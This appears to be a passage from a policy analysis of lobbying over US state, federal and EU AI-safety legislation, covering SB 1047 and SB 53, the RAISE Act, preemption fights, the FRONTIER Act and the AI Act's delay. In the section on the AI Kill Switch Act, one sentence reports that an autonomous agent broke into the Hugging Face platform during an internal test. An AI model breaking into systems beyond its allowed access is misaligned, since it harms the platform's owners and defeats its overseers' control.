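Anthropic's public position changed the most. It declined to support SB 1047 in July 2024, cautiously favoured the amended version in August and supported SB 53 in 2025. But the bills also changed, mostly towards what Anthropic had requested, so its views may have changed less than its public position did.

Anthropic's requested amendments are evidence against the "bootleggers and Baptists" suspicion that large developers back regulation to burden small rivals. In July 2024, the company asked that the state be able to raise the threshold for covered models, which would have exempted more companies. It also wanted a high threshold for firms that adapt somebody else's model. A company trying to burden start-ups would have asked for lower thresholds.

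The letters better fit another self-interested motive, which is to hold competitors to a requirement Anthropic could easily meet. Anthropic said that it already had a safety plan of the kind SB 1047 required and had found it a reasonable burden, while some competitors had no such plan. Critics still accuse the company of seeking rules that disadvantage competitors, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Anthropic replies that its proposals apply only to developers earning more than $500 million a year, which protects start-ups but not large rivals. The company may also be sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk, which it described at length in both letters.

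OpenAI wanted federal action in 2024, when Congress had passed nothing, so its position would have left developers without binding rules for some time. By September 2026 it was promoting "reverse federalism", in which states adopt a common safety standard that might later become a national one. PYMNTS, citing a Politico report, describes a wider shift among technology lobbyists from trying to prevent state laws to trying to make them consistent. OpenAI may have become more comfortable with regulation, or may have decided that similar, fairly mild state laws were the best it could get after Congress failed to override them. Either motive would lead it to support bills like SB 53.

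There is less evidence of lobbying by Google and Meta. Neither is on the Senate's list of SB 53's opponents, though either may have let a trade association object on its behalf.

### New York changed its bill before signing

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process without a veto. The legislature passed the bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to prepare safety protocols against dangers such as AI-assisted weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to propose revisions.

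Industry groups had already failed to stop New York's AI bill in the legislature. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported in November that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were pressing Hochul to reject it. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator back the American Innovators Network. As in California, the governor's decision mattered more than another attempt to persuade dozens of legislators.

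Hochul signed the law in December after securing changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and lowered its maximum penalties. The trade groups did not get the rejection they had asked for, but the law was milder than the version the legislature had passed.

Lobbying and California's example are both plausible explanations for the changes. Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, which gave Hochul a tested text and a reason to avoid imposing different duties on the same companies. The explanations overlap because industry lobbyists also complain about inconsistent state laws. Hochul's drafts and the groups' private proposals would show whether she copied California on her own initiative or at the groups' request.

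Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 despite federal pressure. On 11 December, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some of the offending states' federal broadband money.

### Colorado repealed much of what it had passed

In Colorado, a proposal to weaken AI regulation failed and then returned. The state's 2024 act covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, so it was broader than a frontier-AI law. After an attempt to narrow the act failed in 2025, legislators postponed the act. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President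 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Polis's own aims probably mattered a good deal. He had tried to delay the act in 2025, and Pluribus News reported that he also signalled support for the proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, so he did not need much persuading. Others were also pressing for change. James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's AI bills, told Pluribus News that venture investors' influence was "definitely leaking down to the state level".

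Lawsuits added to the pressure. Broadband Breakfast reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and that Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. PYMNTS wrote in September 2026 that the department had not brought the challenges Trump threatened. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the department had joined xAI's case without starting its own. The available documents don't show how much the governor's reluctance, investors' unhappiness and the litigation each contributed to the outcome.

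Colorado also shows that a law can remain vulnerable after it passes. Opponents of the 2024 act lost the original vote and lost again in May 2025, but got most of what they wanted a year later.

### Connecticut, Utah and Illinois

Connecticut's legislature did not enact Maroney's 2025 bill, even after he removed its rules against discrimination. In 2026 it passed SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA had opposed the bill at a committee hearing on 4 March, two months before it asked for the veto. CCIA therefore had time to seek amendments, and comparing the March and May texts with its proposals would help show whether it got any.

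Utah is the clearest case of a sponsor dropping a bill under pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. PYMNTS reports that he abandoned the bill in 2026 amid pressure from both industry and the White House. The PYMNTS report doesn't show which mattered more.

Fiefia has since defeated a state senator whom an industry-funded political network supported, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require independent audits too. They worry about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. If they add audits, Utah's bill will return stronger than the version that failed, unlike California's.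 The election would then explain the stronger bill better than any change in lobbying.

Illinois had adopted a frontier-safety law, SB 315, by September 2026. With California, New York and Illinois all regulating the same few developers, a company gains less by defeating the next state's bill than it would have in 2024, because it would still have to write safety plans and report incidents elsewhere. This may be one reason lobbyists now put more effort into making the laws alike, though they are still likely to oppose stricter bills. Massachusetts is considering a bill that PYMNTS describes as potentially stronger than all three laws.

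| State and first attempt | Where it stopped | What was dropped | Who switched sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Governor's veto | Release ban, shutdown duty, compulsory audits, cloud-customer checks, new regulator | Anthropic moved from conditional opposition to support; the state Chamber of Commerce softened to "oppose unless amended" | SB 53 became law in September 2025 |
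| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Did not stop; the governor demanded changes | Higher penalties and some differences from SB 53 | No known switch | Law in December 2025 |
| Colorado, rewrite of the 2024 act (2025) | Died at the end of the legislative session | Many of the original act's safety and testing duties | No known switch; the governor already wanted a delay | Replacement signed in May 2026 |
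| Connecticut, Maroney's bill (2025) | Passed the Senate but did not become law | Discrimination rules, before the Senate vote | No known switch; CCIA opposed the 2026 bill throughout | SB 5 became law in 2026 |
| Utah, Fiefia's bill (2026) | Sponsor withdrew it | Nothing yet; lawmakers may add audits | No known switch | Due to return in 2027 |

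## The fight in Congress over overriding state AI laws

In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

Stopping state bills one at a time is slow and does not always work, as CCIA found in Connecticut. A federal preemption law would cover every state at once. Technology companies, the Trump administration and Republican leaders have sought one since the spring of 2025. Because they are now the side trying to pass a law, they have to win at every veto point.

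| Attempt | Main supporters | Main opponents | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May–July 2025 | Republican leaders, OpenAI, Google | Democrats, some Republicans, governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups, Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, autumn 2025 | Trump, House Republican leaders | Consumer groups and much of the alliance that beat the moratorium | Left out of the bill |
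| Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | Trump, technology industry | Democrats, some Republicans, attorneys general, privacy groups | Cannot displace state laws by itself |
| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | Trump, Republican leaders in Congress, CCIA | Privacy groups | No law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Six House members from both parties, software and hardware trade groups | Unions, consumer groups, safety groups, 203 state lawmakers | Replaced by smaller bills |
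| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same six members, with qualified praise from safety groups | Democrats who want stronger state laws to survive | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |

### Why the moratorium lost

In May 2025, the House passed a large budget bill that included the moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

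The budget bill was probably the industry's best chance because special budget rules let the Senate pass it by a simple majority, without the usual 60 votes to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican defections would be enough to remove it.

Those Republicans had several reasons to defect. The moratorium covered nearly all state AI laws, including rules on chatbots used by children and on faked images, so it threatened many people with no particular interest in frontier AI. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium, which would have taken away powers they were already using. The Senate version would also have denied states some federal broadband money unless they gave up their AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law against AI imitations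 of musicians' voices, agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it.

The consumer group Public Citizen later described the opposition as an alliance of Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child-protection groups (quoted in Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). Public Citizen was part of that alliance, but the letters from governors and attorneys general support its description.

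The vote on 1 July makes the opposition look broader than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. By then it was clearly going to lose, and senators who had supported it gained nothing from going on record against their own governors. The vote therefore doesn't show how many senators would have opposed the moratorium in a close fight.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so legislators often attach unrelated provisions that might fail alone. On 18 November 2025, Trump called on House Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules in the defence bill or pass it separately. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the same day that they were considering it.

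This route was harder in one respect, because the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Opponents had also gained a strong argument, that a ban would override states' attempts to respond to harms like those parents had described to senators in September, when they said their children had died by suicide after using chatbots. Republican leaders left the ban out of the final bill. There was no separate vote on the ban, so it is hard to say whose opposition was decisive, but leaders had good reason to avoid a dispute that could delay military spending.

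Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the part of a federal broadband programme's money that is not used for building networks. Lennett reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to list such laws and called on Congress to pass a national standard.

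The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

An executive order does not override a state law as an act of Congress can, so the administration has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a policy statement arguing that a law like Colorado's could be preempted by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that by late November no court had ruled on the theory or on a challenge by the task force.

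The order could still influence legislators who wanted to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of federal money. If a state dropped a bill for this reason, there would be no court ruling and perhaps no record of industry lobbying.

### Concessions to the opposition

The administration's March 2026 legislative framework still asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but it added federal protections for children, limits on AI copies of people's voices and faces, and measures on energy costs. States would keep general consumer and child-protection laws. Blackburn proposed a similar bill, with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

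These concessions closely match the objections that had defeated the moratorium. Blackburn's bill was meant to win over Republicans like her. But the framework offered much less to people worried about catastrophic risks. It opposed a new federal regulator for AI and favoured existing agencies and "industry-led standards". The Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

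Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered more, combining three years of preemption with binding safety duties and outside audits every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft incorporated many provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft would probably also have displaced those laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption clause could cover all three, and Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them.

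Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The opponents again came from both parties. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, would not accept limits on states' power to keep workers safe.

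Opponents of the draft also spent money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI-safety group that criticised the draft, started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts days before the draft's release, Roll Call reported. The ads urged Trahan, a sponsor whose voters live in the state, to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California uses. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. Covered developers' duties increase with their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

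| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a licensed verifier judge continuously whether the safety measures are good enough |

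The spending test closes a gap in the June draft, which applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would have been exempt from those duties, but under the July bill it would need a safety plan and a yearly audit. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would face lighter requirements than under the June draft, because it would fall below the $5 billion threshold for continuous assessment by a licensed verifier.

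For the largest companies, the bill goes further than SB 53. Under SB 53, developers choose their own safety standards, whereas under the federal bill a verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Compulsory audits, which opponents in California removed from SB 53, had returned in a federal bill that industry might accept to get preemption.

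A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set the minimum contents of a safety plan and license the verifiers, so companies could continue lobbying after the bill became law. According to the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the under secretary could raise but not lower the computing, revenue and spending thresholds. If smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom warned they might when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to change the law.

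### Narrower preemption, but with no end date

The sponsors also changed the bill so that it would displace fewer state laws. The June draft covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The July version bars only "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, enforce general laws and set rules for their own agencies.

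In exchange, the July clause made the preemption permanent, whereas the June draft's version would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. State lawmakers had objected even to three years. According to Keith, Fiefia said at a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". By that reasoning, the July clause is worse for states on the subjects it covers, although it covers far fewer subjects than the June draft. A permanent block also takes away the advocates' chance to try again, as in the repeated-contest model.

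The bill also does not define the word "new". It could mean any duty beyond those in the federal act, or only a duty that a state adds after the act passes. SB 53 might survive under the second reading. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, which favours the first reading, but a court would have to decide.

The bill would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a safety plan, but its preemption clause has no delayed start. A state might therefore lose the power to enforce its own requirement months before the federal one applied. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready.

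Several safety groups were friendlier to the July version than to the June draft. *What They're Saying*, a document from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under an earlier name. He called the bill "meaningfully better" but said that important issues remained. The document collects praise, so it does not show how many groups still objected, but it is reasonable evidence that narrower preemption and stricter duties won over some of them. Trahan's office attributes the changes to seven weeks of feedback. The published documents do not show which group asked for which edit, and AI companies may also have asked for some.

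### The November rewrite

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the clause to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement.

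The timing suggests that the election mattered more than any new lobbying campaign. Democrats had just won the House, and Lieu, whom they elected caucus chair on 18 November, had said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that he is drafting his own bill with a federal floor. Alternatively, Trahan may have wanted a floor from the start and conceded the point to get Republican sponsors. Her negotiations with Obernolte would show which explanation is right.

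A floor makes the bill easier to pass in the House but perhaps harder in the Senate, where Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate. Preemption is one of the main things Democrats can offer for those votes. A floor gives companies less, since a developer selling nationally would still have to comply with the strictest state law.

A federal floor also requires somebody to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal act gives every frontier developer 15 days to report an incident, while a state gives them five but exempts companies with under $1 billion in revenue. The state law is stricter for large companies and weaker for small ones. Unless the final text settles such cases, companies and states will take them to court.

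Some obstacles in the new Congress have little to do with AI companies. Incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it could take work away from their own committees, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Meanwhile, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for further AI-safety legislation on 18 November to fill what it called a federal "gap". If California turns them into law before Congress acts, a federal preemption bill will have more state law to override.

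### Bills without preemption also stalled

Besides preemption, other federal AI proposals also failed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Neither proposal became law. Licensing and compulsory testing would have imposed heavier duties than most state laws, so companies had reason to resist them. But milder proposals also made little progress. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which Obernolte and Lieu both supported, went to a committee in May 2025 and had received no markup by late November 2026.

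Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous systems. He introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others, so it might not have covered this breach, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition includes any loss of control over a frontier model.

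### OpenAI's call and the White House accord

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). It had previously supported a moratorium that contained no such rules. The change is still consistent with wanting preemption, because a company can ask for a federal law mainly to avoid fifty state ones. OpenAI's position on a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would help separate the two motives. A company that mainly wanted uniformity would resist a floor, even though one that mainly wanted stronger rules could accept it.

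On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Critics of self-regulation might suspect that the accord was meant to replace legislation, and it did give opponents of a bill a new argument that companies were already acting.

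However, the accord cannot explain most of the delay, which began before the accord was signed. LegiScan's record from early September lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee in July. Saxena reports that on 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. By then, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

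Work on legislation also continued after the accord. Trahan published her stricter outline seven weeks later, and Lieu kept calling for a vote on his shutdown bill before January. The accord does not override state laws, so companies that want uniform rules still need Congress. The accord may have delayed legislation if Republican leaders decided to wait and see whether it worked. Evidence that they dropped a planned hearing or vote because of it would greatly strengthen that explanation.

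### The case for one national standard

The best argument for preemption is that a state that regulates training affects people in the other 49, because a frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country. If California required a test that delayed a model by six months, Texans would probably wait too, although they could not vote for California's legislators. Congress represents both states. It can also fund specialists and use classified weapons information that state regulators seldom see.

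Different state laws can also add work without improving safety. An engineer who fills in three incident forms with different definitions and deadlines has less time to investigate the incident. At the December panel, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave an example of conflicting rules in online safety. Some states require websites to verify users' ages, while other rules restrict the personal information needed to do so. Schruers argued that such conflicts hurt smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state.

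Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, warned that fifty different laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Trahan made a more modest case for the July bill, saying that developers would get "a single, clear national standard" along with independent oversight, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A federal law that required real audits could protect people better than three state laws that don't require them, even if it prevented a fourth state from going further.

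CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue, as businesses adopted AI faster and became more productive. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

If the federal government collected 17 cents of each extra dollar produced, the $561 billion revenue gain would require about $3.3 trillion in additional output. State laws would have to be slowing AI adoption enough to prevent that much growth, and preemption would have to end the slowdown. If state laws caused only a tenth of the assumed slowdown, the revenue gain would fall to about $56 billion.

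The number is also a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act, which would displace catastrophic-risk rules for a handful of developers but leave in place most of the laws that affect a bank or hospital adopting AI. Any savings would presumably be much smaller. A federal budget estimate also gives little weight to harms that state laws might prevent, unless those harms affect taxes or public spending.

### The states' reply

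State lawmakers answer that Congress has repeatedly proposed to remove state rules without passing national ones. The moratorium had no safety standard, and by December 2026 Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law. None of the three speakers at the December panel, including Schruers, expected one soon.

State lawmakers also dispute that a narrow preemption clause would stay narrow. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the draft's clause in court against other state laws. For example, a chatbot company could argue that a child-safety rule really regulated how it trained its model. The July bill reduces this risk by expressly protecting laws on children's safety, but companies could still challenge rules on other subjects.

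Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, where they can try different approaches and Congress can copy those that work. The June draft supports that argument, since it borrowed heavily from state laws. States are also making their frontier AI laws more alike without being forced to by the federal government, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork.

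The two sides are closer on frontier AI than their slogans suggest. Schruers said "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonised approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. States would then have less reason to add their own rules. The two sides would still disagree about what should happen when a new danger appears and Congress does not respond.

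### Money or coalitions

Lobbying money alone is a poor explanation for the defeats. Companies and their trade associations employ far more AI lobbyists than their opponents do, and they had the president's support on preemption, yet they failed to secure either the moratorium or the defence-bill provision. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium offset some of the industry's spending, but its lobbying operation was then much smaller than Meta's or Google's.

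The breadth of the opposition explains more, particularly because it included Republicans. Another hundred Democratic-leaning groups would have changed few votes in a Republican-controlled Senate, but Republican governors and conservative child-safety campaigners could give Republican senators a reason to vote against their own leaders. The later proposals support this explanation, because each time supporters revised preemption, they exempted more of the laws opponents cared about. When the July bill exempted most of those laws and added stricter safety duties, some former critics responded favourably.

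Preemption also failed in large part because its opponents were defending the status quo. Baumgartner and colleagues found that advocates of change usually fail even when the administration does not oppose them. Preemption would therefore probably have failed in any one Congress, however large or small the coalition against it. Federal safety bills failed too, though their opponents were much less varied.

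Money probably better explains why preemption kept coming back. Companies could afford to keep lobbying for it after each defeat, and it always had a sponsor. But Trump's own enthusiasm might have been enough to revive it. His November 2025 post linked preemption to investment and economic growth, which many presidents would want without being lobbied. Drafts exchanged between companies, the White House and Republican leaders before each attempt would show who revived the idea and who wrote the text.

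## Lobbying over the EU AI Act and its delay

Once the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, companies that disliked it needed new legislation to change it, just as technology companies in the US needed a new law from Congress to override state AI laws. The effort in Congress repeatedly failed, but within two years the EU had amended the Act and postponed many of its heaviest duties.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

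The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It would have banned a few uses and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, had no single use, and the proposal contained no specific rules for such models. In 2022 lawmakers had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that builds such a model or on the one that applies it to a high-risk task.

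Google and Microsoft wanted the Act's duties to fall on the company applying the model. OpenAI took a similar position in private, while by 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained the Commission's records of the lobbying through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests.

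| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's version, June 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate, lighter duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models, heavier for the most capable |
| Drop an amendment classing systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work | Dropped | Absent; companies must label some AI-generated content instead |
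| Exempt uses that only assist people, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exemption for systems without a material effect on decisions | Exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". The outcome closely matched OpenAI's requests, but lawmakers also had a legal reason to grant the first one. The high-risk rules require a company to manage the risks of a system's intended purpose, which is hard for a model that people can use for almost anything. Google and Microsoft wanted the same result, so OpenAI's paper may have added little to the pressure on lawmakers. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the separate category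 for foundation models.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the adopted Act. Views about oversight and regulatory design survived better than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake attributes this to the need to write enforceable duties, an explanation that does not depend on lobbying power. Respondents with similar views came from industry, civil society and public authorities.

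The thesis measures how closely views match the Act, so it cannot rule out influence. The consultation also took place before general-purpose models became a major issue. The need for enforceable wording may also help lobbies that can afford lawyers. Legislators could meet OpenAI's request by deleting an amendment, but when a charity asks for AI to respect human dignity, someone else still has to draft the clause.

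### France, Germany and Italy resist

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission began negotiating the final text in June 2023. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article by Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that 66 percent of the meetings members of the Parliament held on AI that year were with corporate interests, as were 86 percent of those held by senior Commission officials. These figures are good evidence of corporate access. But businesses probably ask for more meetings than rights groups do, so they might hold most of them even if officials treated every request equally.

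European companies posed the most serious threat to the new rules. The French start-up Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied its own government. By November, France, Germany and Italy were proposing that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

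Vranken credits O with a key role in turning the French government against the rules. This is plausible, since President Macron was known to listen to O. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among the few European companies building such models, and a government may want to protect a promising domestic industry without being lobbied. Notes of O's meetings with French officials would show whether he changed their position or encouraged one they already held.

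Campaigners and researchers argued for keeping the duties. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and a group of AI researchers published a statement against leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that a company using someone else's model often cannot see or correct problems that arose during the model's training. Corporate Europe Observatory publicised the industry's meetings, while rights groups pressed the Parliament to maintain its position.

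The deal of December 2023 kept binding rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, have a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless they pose systemic risk.

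The Council's voting rules helped keep the duties in the Act. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, more than the share needed to block a law, but a blocking minority must also include at least four countries. Rejecting the deal would also have endangered the entire Act shortly before the June 2024 European elections. All the member states endorsed the deal in February 2024. Later that month, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would protect a European rival to the big US technology companies.

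The resistance still seems to have had an effect. The Parliament's version would have required all foundation-model developers to assess and reduce risks, whereas the final Act requires this only of those whose models pose systemic risk. Mistral and the three governments had reason to welcome that change, but it was also an obvious compromise between the Parliament's position and theirs, so a negotiator could have suggested it without hearing from a company.

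### The liability directive and the code of practice

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. For example, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

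The Commission said it did not expect lawmakers to agree on the directive. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator, blamed industry lobbying. Companies had opposed the directive, but several governments also doubted it was needed, because the EU had just extended its ordinary product-liability rules to software. The Commission withdrew the directive in the same week that the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European technology regulation at a summit in Paris. The speech itself is unlikely to have been the reason, because the Commission prepares its annual work programme over months, though the timing is consistent with US pressure.

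Lobbyists had another chance to influence the rules for general-purpose models, because the Act left many details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission and took comments from about a thousand participants. Campaigners complained that the leading developers had separate workshops with the drafters. Rights groups objected when one draft made it optional to assess some risks, including discrimination. The US government wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

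The code that the Commission published in July 2025 kept its main safety requirements despite opposition from the US government and one of the largest technology companies. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must still assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) says the company was the first US-based developer to sign. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. The developers' comments on each draft would show how much developers had narrowed the safety requirements.

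### From a refused pause to the Digital Omnibus

That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned.

In November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying some of the AI Act's duties after all. The proposal was part of a larger package that also covered privacy law. Before the package was published, the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of consumer groups, warned that it could dismantle core protections, according to MLex's *EU Digital Omnibus would roll back GDPR and AI Act protections*.

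Parliament and Council negotiators expected a deal on the AI part in late April 2026 but disagreed over which products the high-risk rules should cover, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

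| Rules | Date in the original Act | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring or credit-scoring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as toys, lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
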